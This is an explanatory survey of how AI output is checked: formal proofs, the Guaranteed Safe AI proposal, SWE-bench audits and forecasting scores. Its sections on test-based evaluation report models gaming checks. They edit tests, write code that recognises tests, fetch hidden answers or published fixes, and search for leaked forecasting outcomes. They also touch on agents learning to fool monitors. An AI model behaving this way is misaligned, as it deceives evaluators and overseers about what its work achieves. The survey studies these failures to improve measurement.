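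Neither bug contradicts the theorem. The proof doesn't cover the file reader, which is a separate function. It treats compression and decompression as mathematical functions and assumes that the runtime carries them out correctly. A flaw in the kernel, however, could have cast doubt on the proof. To fix the file reader, the developers could specify and prove that it never requests more memory than the file justifies. But the runtime affects every Lean program, so Lean users have to trust it until someone verifies or replaces it.

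The blog post compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Testers found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but found some in its unverified front end. Both cases suggest that proofs work well for the code they cover, and that a buyer should ask which parts of a "verified" product have been proved correct.

### How well AI systems write verified programs

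*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. One task is to add two binary numbers. The precondition requires both inputs to contain only zeros and ones. The postcondition requires the same of the output, and requires its value to equal the sum of the inputs. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

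Their headline success rates are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but these count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and the best single model did considerably worse. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a newer benchmark of classical algorithms, reported still lower rates, even though it tested newer models and gave them more rounds of repair.

| Language | Vericoding: any of nine models | Vericoding: best single model | AlgoVeri: better of Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.3 Codex |
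|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% | 11.7% |

AlgoVeri's tasks are harder, so the drop does not mean that models got worse. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best model score on a fixed set of Dafny programs that needed only proofs rose from 68% to 89% in just over a year. Dafny passes much of the proof work to an automatic solver, which may explain why models do best in it. Lean needs more explicit steps, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the Lean in models' training data is mostly mathematics.

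De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true of a sound proof of a fixed statement, but a model can still exploit a weak statement. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful programs for each language and source of tasks. About 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that an AI system had translated badly from another language, so nearly a quarter of the successes proved something other than what the benchmark intended. In AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash's Dafny success rate fell by about 15% after the researchers excluded programs that passed the checker without following the instructions.

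*AxDafny* (2026) shows how much a specification can leave out. Its AI system produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest problems. When the researchers converted these programs to Python and ran the contest's own tests, six passed, 44 took too long and two used too much memory. None failed for giving a wrong answer, but the contest specifications, like the sorting specification, did not require speed. Python is slow, so the conversion may account for some of the failures.

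In these benchmarks the models received a specification. Writing a specification is a different problem, because it requires turning an informal wish into exact conditions, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out.

Published results on this task are much weaker. The two below come mostly or entirely from models that anyone can download, though, and the strongest commercial models may do better. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gave seven models problems in plain English with no further guidance. Five of the models never produced a verified Dafny program. The best, Gemma 4-31B, succeeded on 55% of the problems within five attempts.

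*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 models on TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many processes run at once. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of the specifications passed a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. None passed with the other three methods, but the errors recorded for those methods include missing modules and clashing directories, so the results may be a poor measure of the models' competence in TLA+.

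De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this could be a program that tries every ordering of a list. An AI system would write a fast program and prove that it always gives the same output as the slow one. This makes specification easier whenever someone can write the slow version.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose applying the same approach to an AI system's effects on the world. They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They compare AI safety with bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below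 0.4% per decade as engineers developed a better theory.

Their proposal has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof or other certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

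The guarantee can be probabilistic. It could set a small upper bound, ε, on the probability of breaking the specification under every world model the developers consider plausible. A society could choose ε much as regulators choose acceptable failure rates for aircraft.

The specification chosen for a drug pump determines what has to be modelled. "The pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams in an hour" is a property of the pump's software, motor and clock. "The pump never harms the patient" also requires a model of the patient's body and of any other drugs the patient takes. It also needs a definition of harm that settles whether a side effect the patient knowingly accepted counts.

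An obvious objection is that harm has no agreed definition and there is no complete model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They say that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise, and they worry about advanced AI partly because specifications tend to differ from what people intended, a fault that a safety specification could share.

They reply that formal theories of harm exist, and that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. For example, engineers can define a safe following distance for cars without a general theory of harm. Developers could also use several specifications at once, or assign probabilities to different ones. Defining harm for one setting seems the most convincing of these answers, but it restricts the guarantee to that setting. Assigning probabilities helps when developers are unsure which definition is right, but it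 helps less when people disagree, because someone has to decide how much weight each group's definition gets.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. De Moura makes the more modest claim that formal specifications make value choices explicit and open to audit. Wallach and colleagues make a similar claim about written definitions, but making the choices explicit does not resolve the disagreement.

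Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should be pessimistic, allowing for dangerous outcomes that cannot really occur. A system that is safe under such a model is safe in reality as long as the model allows for everything that actually happens. But the verifier may then reject useful actions that would have been harmless.

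*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) adds that AI systems can learn world models with measurable error and refine them through experience. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in what a system observes, remembers or plans can still lead to dangerous decisions.

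Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on testing because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so test results may not carry over to later conditions. Their argument also raises a harder problem for learned world models, whose error is measured on past data and may be different in those conditions. Monitoring could help. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model and flag anomalies, and backup controllers that form part of the verified system. This should work best where problems can be detected before they cause damage and there is a safe state to return to.

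### Where ARIA's programme stands

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, was its first director. Its original 2024 plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a specification.

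In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned phase of specialised machine-learning research and moved its £18 million to verification tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann later replaced him as director, and he became a technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and focuses on making society more resilient.

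According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a second round of work on systems that control physical equipment and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA had planned on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, but now considers that hypothesis false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally dangerous model without one.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027. Ammann's plan still lists power grids, medical devices and clinical trials among possible uses, and ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect society's values. But most of the immediate work verifies software that AI systems help to write, rather than the behaviour of those systems. ARIA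 attributes the change to fast AI progress and poor prospects for agreement, so the change is not evidence that anyone tried to specify harm and failed.

### Properties that developers can specify today

Formal verification has succeeded most clearly with software whose correct behaviour people can agree on. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, built verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. AI could make such proofs much less work, but Ammann acknowledges that it is still hard to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system.

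Developers have also specified and proved properties that tests would struggle to establish. De Moura describes a proof that computers following Rabia, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, always agree, however many take part. Developers can also specify that encryption software takes the same time whatever the secret key is, so that an attacker cannot learn the key by timing it.

Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics. A Lean presentation (2026) describes SampCert, which has more than 12,000 lines of proof that its programs draw this noise from the correct probability distribution. Amazon's cloud business uses SampCert in a commercial product. Users still have to trust the tool that converts the Lean code into an executable program, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

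Similar properties could limit what an AI agent can do. A developer might prove that the software around an agent lets it change only the files on an approved list. The proof would hold whatever the agent tried, but it would not show whether the agent's changes to those files were correct.

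## Software judged by tests: SWE-bench and its audits

Few programs come with a formal specification, so developers mostly rely on tests, which cover only the inputs someone thought to try. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses tests to measure how well AI systems fix problems in real software.

SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Users of these projects report faults or request features by posting a description called an issue. Someone then writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it as a pull request, often with new tests to show that the change works. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the patch into the project.

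For example, a user of pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, reported that its diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in a program about what kind of value each variable holds. In the SWE-bench version of this problem, the model receives the user's report and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a patch without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that then run on the patched code:

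- tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue correctly, and
- regression tests, which pass both before and after the human fix and show whether a patch has broken something else.

The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. Some of the original tasks were vague or had tests that could reject a correct fix. So in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies were soon routinely reporting the score with new models.

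Tests are probably the most widely used operational metric for AI systems, mainly for practical reasons. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted in *Research Update* (2025) that tests are reusable, run quickly and need nobody to review the result. Developers have also already written huge numbers of them for their own purposes. A benchmark that uses tests doesn't need a single correct patch to compare answers against, because very different patches can make the program behave correctly. These qualities also make tests a convenient verifier for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

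### Tests that reject correct patches

Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, so it audited 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or task description for 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%).

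In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required a particular way of writing the fix. In the pylint task, for example, the human patch added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load a function by that name. The name isn't in the issue, so a model that fixes the diagrams with a differently named function fails before any test checks a diagram. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not requested. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

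The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not examine the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% rate should not be applied to those tasks, because OpenAI did not choose its sample at random. It chose tasks that o3, one of its earlier reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct patches makes a model fail, so tasks with such tests were especially likely to be selected. Tasks whose tests accept wrong patches were much less likely to be found this way, because a model may pass those tests every time.

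If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just above the best score at the time. But some models had learned details of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for details of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the human patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. A higher score could therefore reflect better memorization of the published fixes, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

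OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the full set). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, put the number at 249 (34.1%).

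These figures come only from OpenAI, which sells models that the benchmark ranks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the whole set, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable because the description was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. This range is lower than OpenAI's estimate but does not necessarily conflict with it, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

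The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

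### Tests that accept wrong patches

Rerunning a benchmark does not reveal errors in its tests, because the same tests give the same verdicts. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that a benchmark scored by one fixed rule has no second rater, so nobody can calculate how reliable its verdicts are. It cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test.

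One way to check the original tests' results is to write more tests, as *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first had a language model write tests for parts of the relevant code that the original tests never ran. They then had a model write patches that contained a subtle mistake but passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch those mistakes. This produced stronger tests for about half of the 500 tasks.

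They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. An earlier attempt, *UTBoost* (2025), had found only 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified, partly by repairing the program that reads the test results. Yu and colleagues report that UTBoost strengthened the tests for only ten tasks.

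Extra tests can also introduce the opposite error. One task asks for a change in how Django, a tool for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The original tests used only passwords stored as text. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password stored in another form, such as a number, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert it to text. The human patch does convert it, and without the conversion a number would cause an error. But the task description, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention such passwords, so one of OpenAI's auditors could arguably have called the new test too wide.

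Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by loosening any new test that rejects a correct alternative patch. They decide which alternatives are correct by a majority vote of three language models, so the 19.8% figure depends partly on those votes. The real share of wrong patches could be somewhat lower, or higher if the new tests still miss mistakes.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch can fix the problem and still be unfit to use, perhaps because nobody else can understand it. In a 2025 METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects. Its patches passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none could be merged as they stood.

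Four of those 15 patches passed all the tests. One lacked a core function, all four needed better tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a passing patch would take 26 minutes to repair on average, about a third of the time a maintainer needed to do the whole task. The model therefore saved some work, though these estimates are rough and did not come from the maintainers.

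In METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks. Five models had written the patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and they did not know which patches came from people.

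The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

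- poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's standards,
- damage to other parts of the code, and
- failure to fix the problem in the issue.

Only the last two are errors that better tests could be expected to catch. The tests were not meant to measure quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models in the study, and test scores alone would not show this difference.

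METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after review. METR also expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. They rejected nearly a third of the human patches, which shows that their judgement is noisy too, although they rated those patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average.

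METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue. OpenAI found that tests often reject correct patches, but it used a looser standard and drew its sample from tasks that models often failed. It counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR counted only cases in which the tests had rejected a patch good enough to merge. METR's sample is also small, so although one in 27 is 3.7%, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

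### What happens when models optimise for the tests

OpenAI, Yu and METR all examined tests that models could not see. In everyday programming, an agent can usually read the tests and rerun them until they pass. The agent then optimises for the tests, with the risks that Goodhart's law describes.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating their instructions. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and changed the tests to contradict the task description. For example, if the description calls for a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. A model that follows the description must fail the changed tests, so any pass is a violation. The researchers told the models to put the description first, not to alter the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

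GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in the version where the researchers altered a single expected result, and 54% in the version where they added a test that directly contradicted an existing one. Models passed by editing the tests, or by writing code that gave the expected result only when a test was running. More capable models tended to pass more often, but newer Claude models passed less often than an older one. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of impossible tasks made from short programming-contest problems, so how often a model does this depends heavily on the setting.

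These rates do not show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. Some violations may also have been misunderstandings. In one case, a model defended a wrong result as necessary for compatibility with older code, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used solvable tasks instead. Agents had to build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system's core. They could see tests of individual features, such as selecting or grouping records in a database. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, as a real user would. The agents passed almost all the visible tests but often did far worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the difference was 43 to 48 percentage points.

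The difference grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, exceeded only by the worst tenth of runs, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. More rounds of improvement did not reliably reduce it. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent clearly gamed the visible tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised them and returned memorised answers, but a program whose features fail in combination may just contain ordinary bugs. In either case, the visible tests overstate how well the program works.

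For METR (2026), gaming made one of its main measurements unusable. In June it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the evaluation has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. The estimate depends on how METR scores those runs:

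| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules, but underestimates its ability if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have solved all of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids assuming either success or failure, but removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate of a capable model.

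METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

Researchers disagree about what happens when developers use flawed tests as a reward in training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one account, training is robust to false accepts and any reward hacking was already present in the model, while in the other, training amplifies reward hacking.

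*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes evidence for both. In one experiment, weak tests inflated the reward during training but did not affect accuracy on separate tests. In another, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking. Two began to exploit the tests within 100 steps of further training, and their real performance collapsed. The other four rarely or never exploited the tests. These results are compatible if a flaw does little harm until a model finds it and can use it repeatedly.

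### Repairs with measured effects

Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce violations on their impossible tasks. Unless marked otherwise, the figures in the table are for the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

| Repair | Effect on violations | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to nearly zero | Models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks |
| Let models read the tests but not change them | Fell, especially for models that mostly edited tests | Did not prevent code written to recognise a test |
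| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; on contest problems, 92% to 1% | Much weaker on realistic tasks |
| Let the model stop and ask for human help | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% | Much smaller effect for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Have another model look for cheating | Caught 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks and 86–89% on contest problems | Missed cheating with a plausible excuse |

Hiding the tests is the most effective repair in the table, but it works only if they stay hidden. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to obtain information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted code containing the expected answer. When a benchmark is based on public projects, the agent may also find the human solution online. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the original patch on GitHub several times, and METR had to exclude those attempts.

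The option to stop is promising because it has little downside and gives the model an acceptable response when the task is faulty. Its effect on GPT-5 suggests that many violations came from repeatedly prompting the model to try again. Zhong and colleagues found some support for this across all the models. Allowing repeated submissions raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the violation rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

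Tests check only the final patch, so they cannot reveal that an agent copied it from the original pull request or tampered with the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes addressing this during training by closing known leaks and adding a second model that monitors how the agent works. But the agent can also learn to game the monitor. METR saw it as a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious. It credited OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

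Reviewing tests can improve them, and AI can do some of the reviewing. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers generally agreed that the tasks flagged by an automated filter were flawed. However, the engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents did so for 4.1%, so the agents may be worse at noticing what a test fails to check. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in that audit, so the filter's miss rate is unknown.

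OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for AI models. It also points to GDPval, a benchmark with privately written tasks and trained reviewers who grade each answer as a whole. Such grading covers qualities that tests omit, but it is expensive and far too slow to supply rewards for training. METR suggests that language models might do some of the grading, but says it is unclear how well they can replace tests on more subjective work.

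## Forecasting: scoring answers before the truth is known

A developer can test a program as soon as it exists, but nobody can check a forecast of next month's inflation until next month. Because the truth is delayed rather than unknown or disputed, a forecaster can commit to a probability now, and after the event someone can declare what happened, which is called resolving the question. A formula then turns the probability and the outcome into a score.

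### Scores that reward honesty

The usual formula for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. Over many such days, a forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. One who reports 1.0 scores 0 on the wet days and 1 on the dry days, for an average of 0.30. Reporting 0.5 costs 0.25 whatever the weather. In general, if the true chance is *q*, the average score is

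*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot influence the first part, and the second part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe. A score with this property is strictly proper, and Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, note that it gives forecasters an incentive to be truthful. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the distance between *p* and *o*, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so a model trained on this score would learn to claim certainty.

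The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If someone forecasts 99% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. At 99.9% the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite.

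An infinite penalty is awkward in training, since one question would outweigh all the others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis, limits the loss on any question to 5. A limit like this slightly weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. If the true chance is 99%, an honest forecast has an average loss of 0.056, while a claim of certainty has an average loss of 0.050.

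Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). An equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest scores 0.09. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

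All these results are averages, because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 100% will outscore one who says 70% seven times out of ten. Even an average can depend heavily on one question when it covers few of them. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers 16 races. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Their Brier score was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for the prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Alaska's race was still undecided, and the company calculated these scores by assuming a Democratic win there. A Republican win would raise them to 0.108 and 0.130, and both increases are larger than the original gap of 0.015.

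### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half from public datasets, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. Unlike with SWE-bench, models can't have memorised the answers, because the answers don't exist yet.

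The human baseline dates from 2024, when 39 superforecasters and a sample of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model. Models have since faced different questions, so a plain Brier score would favour whoever got the easier ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes an adjusted score that gives less credit for doing well on easy questions and a smaller penalty for doing badly on hard ones. By autumn 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better).

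In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions mostly reward looking things up.

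"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test gave Cassi a p-value of 0.41, so a gap of the observed size could easily arise by chance between two equally good forecasters. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were 0.14 to 0.16, which makes a real human lead over them more plausible.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone in 2024, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they update their forecasts. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one of its forecasters worries that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time. The institute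 planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids an ageing baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, it ran a tournament with 297 scored questions for 173 bots, most of them from outside developers, and gave 99 of the questions to ten of its professional forecasters. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It then combined these forecasts into one and did the same for ten leading bots, which it had picked by their results on the other questions.

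The table shows the bot team's average score against the Pros. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the Pros did better. The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
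| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Metaculus (2026) launched the current version of this benchmark in February, it projected that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027. The gap had almost closed by the summer. Even so, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. The bots are stronger as a small, carefully chosen team, but a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

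The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest that anyone can enter. On September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups with more than $15m in combined funding. The questions ranged from the price of oil to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and forecasters earned more points the closer they were to the true answer and the longer they stayed close.

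The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, so the win is weaker evidence than the near-tie with the Pros. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, compares such wins to exhibition results. Together, the tournaments suggest that the best AI systems perform about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

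### Training on questions that have already resolved

Waiting months for each reward would make training impractically slow, so developers use questions whose outcomes are already known. The model forecasts as if the event were still to come, and the reward is its score against the actual outcome.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) built a training environment from more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Their model, a version of the open model Qwen3.5, could search the web, read pages and look up financial data before it gave a probability. The reward was based on the Brier score. Earlier projects gave their models a fixed set of articles during training, so the models couldn't learn from the reward what to look for.

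Afifi and colleagues scored forecasts on 265 questions with a variant of the Brier score they call soft-Brier. The trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better), while the trained model cost about 5% as much to run. A lead of 0.002 is probably too small to mean anything, so the gain is mostly in cost. If soft-Brier uses the ordinary Brier scale, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which suggests that either the questions were very hard or neither model forecast them well.

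Training on past questions is risky because the web now contains the answers. A model that finds one can report near-certainty and receive an almost perfect reward, so training would teach it to search for leaked answers. This is a form of reward hacking, and it is useless for forecasting events still in the future. Afifi and colleagues used several layers of filters to restrict searches to information published before each question's cutoff date. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that its training objective is proper, provided that nothing the model reads, including its notes from earlier dates, reveals more about the outcome than the dated sources do. Under that condition, the same outcome can be used to score forecasts from several dates. A forecast of 40% in January and one of 80% in March may both have been the best available at the time.

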